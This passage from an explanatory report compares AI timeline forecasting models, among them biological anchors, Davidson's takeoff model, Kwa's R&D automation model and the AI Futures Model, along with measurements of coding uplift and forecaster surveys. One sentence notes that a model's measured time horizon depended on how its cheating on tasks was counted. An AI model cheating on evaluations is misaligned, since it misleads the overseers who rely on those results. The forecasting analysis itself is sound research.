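The last column assumes that every requirement is exactly its median, and it passes 50% in 2044. Each anchor is actually a wide distribution. Suppose that for each one, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1,000 of the median in either direction. In 2044, the medium-horizon anchor then contributes only half of its 30%, and the six anchors together give 45%. The total reaches 50% in 2046.

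Cotra's full model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Epoch's explainer swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, but this delays the 50% date in the simplified version by little more than a year.

In a post about the *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". She thought the model probably gave too much weight to early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too little to late ones, because by then researchers may have found approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods.

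### What later models changed

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) derives the compute requirement from scaling laws rather than from comparisons with the brain. The part of a language model's error that more scale could remove reflects how far its text differs from text that people write.

Suppose a judge reads a passage and tries to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If the model's avoidable error is 0.01 per token (in natural-log units), each token typically multiplies the judge's odds in favor of the right answer by e^0.01. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 then takes ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 tokens. If more training compute cuts the avoidable error to 0.001, it takes about 4,600 tokens.

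The forecaster chooses a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, at which writing that is hard to tell from a human's would imply that the model can do the research itself. The scaling law then gives the compute required. This estimate is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess, because an AI could do useful research without imitating researchers so closely. It depends on the forecaster's choice of length and on the scaling law holding far beyond the models used to fit it.

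Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, keeps her requirement and changes the projection. In her model, compute and algorithms improve at set rates whatever AI can do. In Davidson's, AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy, which speeds up both. He writes the effective compute of the largest run as

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

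so the growth rates of the three parts add up. His main question was how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and take organisations less than a year.

Davidson guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the step would take eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raises this to 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and the economy lowers it to five. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results fell between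 0.8 and 12.5 years.

The gradual automation of research has a smaller effect on the arrival date. Davidson's median for AGI is 2043, while Cotra's model with the same requirements gives 2053. Part of that ten-year difference comes from higher limits on spending and from allowing developers to run AI systems on enormous amounts of compute. (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for Davidson's original settings.) Davidson's median requirement is about 10³⁶ FLOP. The simplified version above has a median requirement of around 10³⁵, and this accounts for about four of the six years between that version's 2046 and Cotra's 2052.

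Epoch's GATE model (2025) also bases its compute requirement on the brain and lets AI automate research, but it calculates spending within the model. Investors put money into chips because they expect automation to be profitable, the chips make more automation possible, and the resulting growth provides money for more chips. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034 at its median settings.

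### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander writes that Cotra's median of around 2050 no longer seems plausible, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He is comparing her forecast with other forecasts, and 2050 could still turn out to be right because no transformative model exists yet. Her inputs are easier to check because Epoch has since measured them.

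John Crox made this check for Davidson's model in a 2025 report card, and Alexander applies most of it to Cotra's model too. By Epoch's figures, effective compute grew 10.7× a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3× a year. Over five years, 3× a year compounds to 243×, while 1.3× a year compounds to less than 4×.

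Her estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom. The amount halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no AI can yet do. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3×, and the rest is the gap between the paper's 1.7× and 3×. Alexander attributes the paper's low figure to its benchmark: matching AlexNet had become easy and few improvements remained, while progress at the frontier was faster.

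Cotra had marked this input as weak. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of compute, but that neither accounted for training runs getting longer. This assessment is generous to Cotra's assumptions for the period after 2025, when her spending and price trends together increase physical compute by only 1.9× a year. Spending has not slowed as she expected. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

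Changing one input at a time in the simplified version shows which errors matter. In the rows where compute grows faster, hardware prices fall as before, and higher spending supplies the extra growth until spending reaches its limit.

| Inputs | 50% date |
|---|---|
| As in the simplified version | 2046 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6× a year | 2046 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year from 2020 | 2033 |
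| Both changes | late 2030 |

Faster spending alone doesn't change the median, because spending reaches its limit in 2030 instead of 2042, but both versions have the same amount of compute after 2042. Better algorithms have no such limit in this calculation, so they bring the date forward by 13 years. This supports Alexander's diagnosis. The last row is an optimistic case because it also requires a single training run that costs almost $300 billion in 2030.

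Reruns of the full models support the same conclusion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data on compute and algorithms. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s and call for outsiders to test the most influential models, as happens with climate and economic models.

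Even the corrected input is uncertain. The experiments with small models suggest that algorithms might improve more slowly once compute growth slows, in which case the 2033 date in the table would be too early.

### The missing measurement

Updating the growth rates does not reduce the uncertainty about how much compute is required. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's method because, he argued, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the total for one gives no information about the total for the other. He also argued that averaging several uninformative guesses does not produce an informative one. The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize because it depends on how many worms were alive at a time, and nobody has shown a link between that number and the compute needed to train an AI.

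The odder anchors have little effect on the median. Giving the medium-horizon anchor all the weight in the simplified version moves the median only from 2046 to 2044. But the forecast then depends almost entirely on one guess about horizon length. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by about eight years if effective compute grows 2.5× a year, but by less than three if it grows 10.7× a year. Relying on one guess is therefore somewhat less of a problem in practice than it was, as long as growth stays that fast.

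*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra's report by arguing that most of the critique concerns assumptions she never made about how developers will build transformative AI and how closely her compute estimates should determine anyone's overall forecast. Holden Karnofsky makes the related point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that training one huge model with known methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when such training becomes affordable is a rough latest date for the technology. A cleverer method could only make it arrive sooner.

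Such a bound holds only if brute force would eventually work. Cotra's argument that it would is stronger than the worm arithmetic suggests. She estimates that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. It played a complex strategy game well, so evolution's total computation is probably more than enough. This makes a very high compute requirement less likely, but the remaining range still spans many orders of magnitude.

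Alexander defends Cotra's model by arguing that it got the mechanism right. In 2020 it was far from obvious that progress would come mainly from larger training runs, or that "effective compute" would be a useful way to measure it, and he thinks both ideas have held up well. That is good evidence for projecting compute, but not for choosing 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP over a requirement a thousand times higher or lower, because larger runs would have produced better models under any of these requirements.

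Recent training runs provide some evidence about the compute requirement. With algorithms improving 3× a year, Grok 4's training was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, above the lifetime anchor's median, and the result was not transformative. By Cotra's own reasoning, forecasters should now rule out requirements below that level, but the simplified version puts less than a tenth of its probability there. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares XPT answers with Cotra's inputs, but those answers do not cover the requirement.

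The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain for this purpose. It argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that benchmark results now provide better evidence. Its model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the level the project thinks full automation of coding would require, then estimates the effective compute needed to reach it. The forecaster still has to guess how long a horizon is enough, but can compare that guess with each new AI model's results.

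## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI that does part of the research speeds up progress toward better AI, but the estimate of the compute required is still based on the human brain. More recent models of this feedback loop start from what AI can already do.

Two things slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and even an AI that writes code instantly has to wait for experiments to finish. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

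### A loop with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, built a small model of the loop in about 15 hours. He describes it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note from February 2026. The model forecasts f, the share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI can do, using two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

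f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_hac))

S′ is the rate at which S rises, and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency, so that C × S is effective compute | Grows 5× a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then growth falls from 2× a year in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058 |
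| L | Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of R&D tasks that AI can do | 0.25–0.5 in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How strongly research output responds to labour (α) and compute (ζ) | α + ζ is 0.8–1, and α / (α + ζ) is 0.12–0.35 |
| β | How quickly further software gains get harder | 0.3–1 |
| v | How quickly extra effective compute turns into automation | 1/v is 1.5–4.2 |
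| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the starting value of f |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, which he took from other models and from asking around.

The term L / (1 − f) applies the bottleneck rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks, f, instantly, while people spend all their time on the rest. If AI does 90% of a ten-hour job, one hour of human work remains, and no further improvement in the AI's part can shorten it. The speed-up is therefore 1 / (1 − f).

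| Share of tasks AI can do (f) | Speed-up of labour | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33× | 1.06× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.16× |
| 0.9 | 10× | 1.6× |
| 0.99 | 100× | 2.6× |

The last column uses the middle of Kwa's ranges, where α is about 0.21. Research output rises much less than labour because output depends mostly on compute. With ζ at 0.69, ten times as much compute multiplies output by 4.9.

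The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the first equation by S shows that software's percentage growth equals research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.65, the midpoint of its range, a company whose software has become ten times better needs 4.5 times as much research output to keep improving at the same percentage rate. It needs twice as much if β is 0.3 and ten times as much if β is 1.

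Running both equations forward with every range at its midpoint shows how these effects combine. The run assumes that compute doubles in 2029.

| January | Tasks AI can do | Speed-up of labour | Software growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6× | 5.0× |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4× | 4.4× |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| 2029 | 89% | 8.8× | 4.3× |
| 2030 | 94% | 17× | 3.3× |
| 2031 | 97% | 31× | 2.9× |
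| 2032 | 98% | 55× | 2.7× |
| 2033 | 99% | 97× | 2.6× |

The labour speed-up grows sixtyfold over these seven years, yet software growth slows. Automation multiplies research output by only 2.4, while extra compute multiplies it by about 47. In this model, automation mainly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and extra compute accounts for most of the remaining progress.

The midpoint run reaches 99% around January 2033. Kwa also draws many sets of values from the ranges and gets a median of late 2032, although a list of observations in the same note gives mid-2032. In most of his runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

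Kwa made the model conservative on purpose. AI approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, and software progress can't keep accelerating unless compute or staff grow faster. Once f is close to 1, the labour speed-up grows roughly as effective compute to the power v, so research output grows as effective compute to the power α × v. For software growth to accelerate on its own, α × v would have to exceed β. The most favourable values in his ranges give 0.35 × 0.67, or 0.23, which is below the lowest β of 0.3.

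### Which parameters matter

A sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time while the others keep their usual ranges, and measures how far the median date moves. In Kwa's analysis, β and v matter most. The median moves to 2034 if β is 0.9, and to 2036 if 1/v exceeds 3.6, which means effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

Labour's share of research output barely matters in the model, because a company that depends less on labour depends more on compute, and both grow quickly.

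Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion is stronger than his analysis supports. His range for 1/v extends to 4.2, and if the distribution is symmetric, about a tenth of his draws lie above 3.6.

Treating the parameter ranges as independent also ignores a connection between them. Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as a main uncertainty but fixes the current rate at 5× a year. Starting the midpoint run at 3× delays 99% automation by only four or five months, because software that improves more slowly at first also takes longer to reach the harder problems. But if progress were only 3× a year despite fast growth in staff and compute, ideas would probably be getting harder to find faster than Kwa assumes. That would be a reason to raise β, which delays 99%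 automation much more.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters because it separates skills that Kwa combines. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the forecast into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
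2. AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research at least as well as the best people.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

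The same formulas apply in every stage, and the model repeats this cycle:

1. Effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human and AI labour on those tasks add up to the company's coding labour.
3. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment.
5. The resulting research effort improves software, with the same penalty for harder ideas as in Kwa's model.
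6. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

The second step of the AI Futures Model differs from Kwa's bottleneck rule because companies can substitute a little between tasks, for example by running more automated tests and doing less manual checking. If automated tasks took no time, the model's default setting would give a speed-up of 1 / (1 − f)^1.5. At 50% automation this is 2.8×, compared with 2× under Kwa's rule, and at 90% it is 32×, compared with 10×. In practice automated tasks do take time, so the model's speed-ups are smaller than this.

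The model then discounts the extra labour using an exponent for parallel work. The default is about 0.5, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. Experiment compute limits the benefit further. The model's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times, so the size of this bottleneck is very uncertain.

The two models also differ on whether AI can automate everything. The AI Futures Model's automation curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of capability, where Kwa's curve would still be at 95%. The AI Futures Project finds a curve that levels off at 100% unrealistic because it would leave some tasks that people always do better. Kwa considers the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

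### Research taste and self-sustaining acceleration

The model measures research taste by how much value a researcher gets from the same experiments. The first version set taste at 1 for the median researcher at an AI company and 3.7 for someone at the 99.9th percentile. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each increase in effective compute, and AI gradually replaces the people it surpasses.

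This scale is hard to check beyond the human range. A researcher three standard deviations above the median makes experiments about 3.7 times as valuable, so one nine standard deviations above would make them 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable. Nobody knows whether such a researcher's ideas would be that much better.

Taste matters most in the third stage because it makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more compute. Extra coding labour helps less and less, since the company can't run all the experiments its AIs could write. Whether progress accelerates on its own depends on how quickly taste improves as software gets better and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

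Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If the amount of compute is fixed, taste grows as S^m, while the effort needed to maintain the same growth rises as S^β. Software growth therefore changes as S^(m−β), and it accelerates whenever

m > β

Suppose β is 0.5, so that once software is ten times better, it takes 3.2 times as much research effort to keep it improving at the same rate. If m is 0.6, taste improves fourfold and growth speeds up by about a quarter. If m is 0.4, taste improves only 2.5-fold and growth slows by about a fifth. The accelerating case is called a taste-only singularity because it needs no improvement in coding and no extra chips.

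About 38% of simulations met this condition with the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, chose for the first version. There is little evidence on the crucial parameter. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Kokotajlo left his at 3. Choosing a research direction rarely has a checkable answer, so the result may not apply to the work the forecasting model is meant to represent.

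### How the model produces a probability

The AI Futures Model uses Monte Carlo sampling to turn uncertainty about its inputs into uncertainty about dates. The forecaster specifies a probability distribution for each parameter. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model and records when each milestone arrives, then repeats the process many times. If AC arrives before 2030 in 600 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of that happening is 60%.

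That percentage includes only the uncertainty the forecaster put in. More runs reduce random sampling error, but they can't reveal a missing bottleneck or correct a range that is too narrow.

The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the compute needed for AC. In that version, one parameter could outweigh all the others: the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the previous one. Kwa found that changing it could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

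The effect is large because it compounds. In the earlier extrapolation of METR's trend, a 10% change per doubling in either direction spread the date for 100-year tasks over more than seven years. Past data are too noisy to detect differences this small, and Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to measure the parameter precisely, so he left time horizons out of his own model.

### Using uplift instead of time horizons

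The AI Futures Project also looked for a replacement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two weaknesses of the original approach: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, if any finite one does, and people strongly disagree about how the trend will bend. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies.

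An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the wait until AC is

T = d × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated an uplift of 2× in August 2026 and 20× at AC, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

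Kwa's equations suggest why uplift minus 1 might grow exponentially. Under his bottleneck rule, it equals (C × S / E_hac)^v, so it grows at a steady percentage rate if effective compute does. His model therefore also implies a doubling time, which in early 2026 is about nine months at the middle of his ranges and runs from five to 14 months across his range for v.

The table shows how the AC date changes with the current uplift and the doubling time, keeping the target at 20×.

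| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | March 2029 | April 2030 | April 2033 |
| 1.2× | July 2028 | May 2029 | July 2031 |
| 2× | November 2027 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 4× | May 2027 | September 2027 | August 2028 |

The choice of target uplift affects the forecast much less. The full AI Futures Model implies a median uplift of 32× at AC, and using that figure instead of 20× delays the date by only three and a half months at a five-month doubling time. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over extrapolating time horizons, where raising the required horizon from one work-month to 100 work-years adds ten doublings, or well over three years at METR's 131-day doubling time.

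The full model can now use uplift, time horizons or company revenue to set the capability needed for AC, and each author chooses how to weight the three. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, and the revenue method combines this trend with a guess about how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

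Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates, which they took as somewhat encouraging. The same people chose the parameters for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

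### Measuring uplift

The best experiments on uplift come from METR, which pays experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they plan to do and then randomly allows or forbids AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second experiment, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, February 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
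|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who also took part in the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% | about 1.2× |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | about 1.04× |

Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

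Leaving a few tasks out of a study can greatly change the uplift it measures. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI speeds them up by 1.2×. A tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. The overall uplift is 2.2×, but a study that omits the tenth task measures 1.2×. However, some large savings may be on work that nobody would have done without AI, and then the time saved overstates the value gained.

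The study also missed some of the benefit of running several AI agents at once, because developers found it hard to say how long each task took when they worked on something else in the meantime. And it measured open-source developers with late-2025 tools, while the AI Futures Model depends on the uplift at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04× as something like a lower bound.

Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. In September 2025, staff selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool gave a median answer of 1.25× with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean was 4× with Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings in seven months. Because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in capability, Lifland and colleagues spread the same growth over about a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.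 Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

If staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, the estimated level is too high but the doubling time is still correct. If the exaggeration has grown over time, the estimated doubling time is also too short. The two surveys also used different averages and different groups of people, so part of the measured growth may come from these differences.

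In a May review, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey, in the company's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Company output data are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

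### Working backwards from the pace of progress

Uplift can also be inferred from how much faster AI is improving. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the overall acceleration at about 2×, though it thought anything from 1.3× to 3× possible, and attributed very roughly 80% of it to AI. The size of the acceleration surprised even the AI Futures Project.

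Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this result to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Software is only one source of growth in effective compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses 2 to 3 times.
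2. Better software requires both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary uplift is higher, perhaps about 10×.

Small changes to the starting figure greatly change the labour uplift required. If software and compute had contributed equally to past growth, a 1.3× acceleration would require a labour uplift of only 2.6× in the second step, and a 3× acceleration would require 25×. The assumption that labour and compute matter equally is just as important. Kwa thinks labour matters less. With his highest value for α, making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes a labour uplift of about 14×, and at the middle of his ranges it takes about 76×.

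If METR's estimate is right, Kwa's parameters are probably wrong. In his midpoint run, software growth slows slightly during 2026, when Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before. Research may depend more on labour than he assumed, or AI may improve the choice of experiments as well as speeding up coding.

Cotra notes that her 10× is close to the roughly 12× that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls in October. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's central estimate is also questionable, because the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate real improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,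 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't examine it.

### What the simple and complex models can answer

The three-parameter uplift model estimates only when AC will arrive if a trend continues. Compute isn't one of its inputs, so it can't be used to study what would happen if chip supply slowed. Kwa's model can be used for this because it includes compute. Its two equations fit in a spreadsheet, so a sceptic can find the assumption they disagree with and change it. But it combines coding and research taste into one share of tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how long it would take to get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence.

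The AI Futures Model can make that estimate. Since August 2026 it has also simulated the leading company's training runs, so the project can estimate how policies that restrict compute would affect progress. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, because a new algorithm now helps only after the company has trained a model with it. Earlier versions left out this delay. They also assumed, as an approximation, that AI contributed nothing to the current pace of research, which would have made AC forecasts too early as AI's contribution grew. Such mistakes can be corrected in a complex model, but they are harder for outsiders to find there.

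Both models leave out AI's effects on the wider economy, which could pay for more chips, and on hardware research, which could help produce them. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume companies proceed as fast as technically feasible, so the forecasts don't include the chance that governments or companies slow AI development.

The extra detail affects the arrival date less than the disagreement about uplift does. Kwa's midpoint run reaches an uplift of 2× in August 2026, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate, but doesn't reach 20× until about April 2030, nearly two years after Kokotajlo's estimate of May 2028. The comparison is loose, since Kwa's uplift covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but the gap comes entirely from how quickly uplift grows, which researchers can measure. Kwa doubts that anyone can backtest his model on data from before 2026, because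 AI automated so little research then. But by January 2028, his midpoint run gives an uplift of 4.3× and Kokotajlo's estimates give about 11×, and researchers should be able to distinguish these even with an imperfect study.

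## Joining model output with human judgement

Forecasters rarely publish a model's output as their final view. Many parameters of the AI Futures Model are guesses, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* advises readers not to trust it, or any other model, completely. The project still prefers having a model, partly because its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better track record than intuition alone.

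Research outside AI mostly supports that guess. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical rules with trained professionals. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, and people in only 6–16%.

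Those studies covered recurring events, such as relapses, parole violations and failed college courses, so researchers could fit a rule to many known outcomes. AGI has no such record. The evidence therefore favours models most on questions like next year's time horizon, and has little bearing on the date when AI will automate research.

### A measured trend as the starting point

The simplest way to combine model output with human judgement is to start from a measured trend and use judgement to decide how far to depart from it. This approach suits a question reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4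 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every d months, the trend gives

horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/d)

A seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours, the same as the experts' median. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours, and the 89 days that METR measured for models since 2024 gives almost 11. The experts may not have done this calculation, but if they did, they used METR's oldest and slowest trend, three months after METR had published faster ones. All these figures are slightly low, because the record-holding model was already out when the survey opened. If it was two months old, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours.

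On the longer-range question, the median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters chose 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, which is less than nine months on the seven-month trend, but the experts' two medians leave three to four years for it. Medians for two questions need not describe any one person's view, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. Still, the experts' medians stayed on the trend for eight months and then dropped far below it, and no published calculation explains the change.

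*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar choice by an individual forecaster around the start of 2026. The best measured 50% horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15. Doubling every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, would have given about 34 hours, and the 89-day rate about 86. The forecaster adjusted toward these newer estimates, but only by a small part of the difference.

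#### What METR has measured since

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the LEAP survey closed. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 9% below the experts'. The METR chart behind Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November, shows about four hours for the same model, which would already exceed all three medians.

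Stronger models followed, but their results are hard to compare with the forecasts. In mid-August, METR's chart still had no entry newer than Mythos Preview. METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published horizon, and warned that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. A single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has limited staff. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the model's cheating. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, far too few to fit a horizon curve. The tasks included a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual arguments.

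METR's November suite has longer tasks, so it can measure stronger models. The Information reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the best 80% horizon is now roughly 7 to 10 hours. That would be above even the four-month trend, though both assumptions are uncertain.

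#### How the test ceiling affects the answer

METR distrusts measurements above 16 hours on its older suite. An 80% horizon of three hours is well below that limit, so the limit affects it less than it affects the 50% horizon. But METR takes both values from the same fitted curve, so an unreliable slope affects the 80% value too.

The bigger problem is deciding which task suite the question resolves on. If it resolves on the older suite, and METR publishes no more results from that suite, the recorded maximum will stay at its May level even if AI has improved a great deal. If it resolves on the new suite, part of any increase since April may come from the change of tasks. LEAP's panelists therefore had to forecast METR's publishing decisions as well as AI progress.

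Traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold noticed this. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is a market on whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. With the price at 86%, one trader wanted to bet that the question would end without a valid answer, because the 50% measurement was about to fail and METR might not continue. Mythos Preview cleared the threshold by six minutes. METR's March correction had cut some models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would lower it to 2 hours 29 minutes and reverse the result.

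A question writer can avoid some of this by naming the task suite in advance and stating what happens if METR stops using it. A range of acceptable values would also help, since the current tests can't distinguish 2 hours 55 minutes from 3 hours 5 minutes.

### Forecasters' judgements as model inputs

People can also forecast a model's inputs and have the model calculate the date. Participants in the XPT forecast spending on the largest AI training run and improvements in algorithms, which happen to be inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that derives a compute requirement from scaling laws. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put those forecasts into the model and kept Epoch's settings for everything else.

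| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
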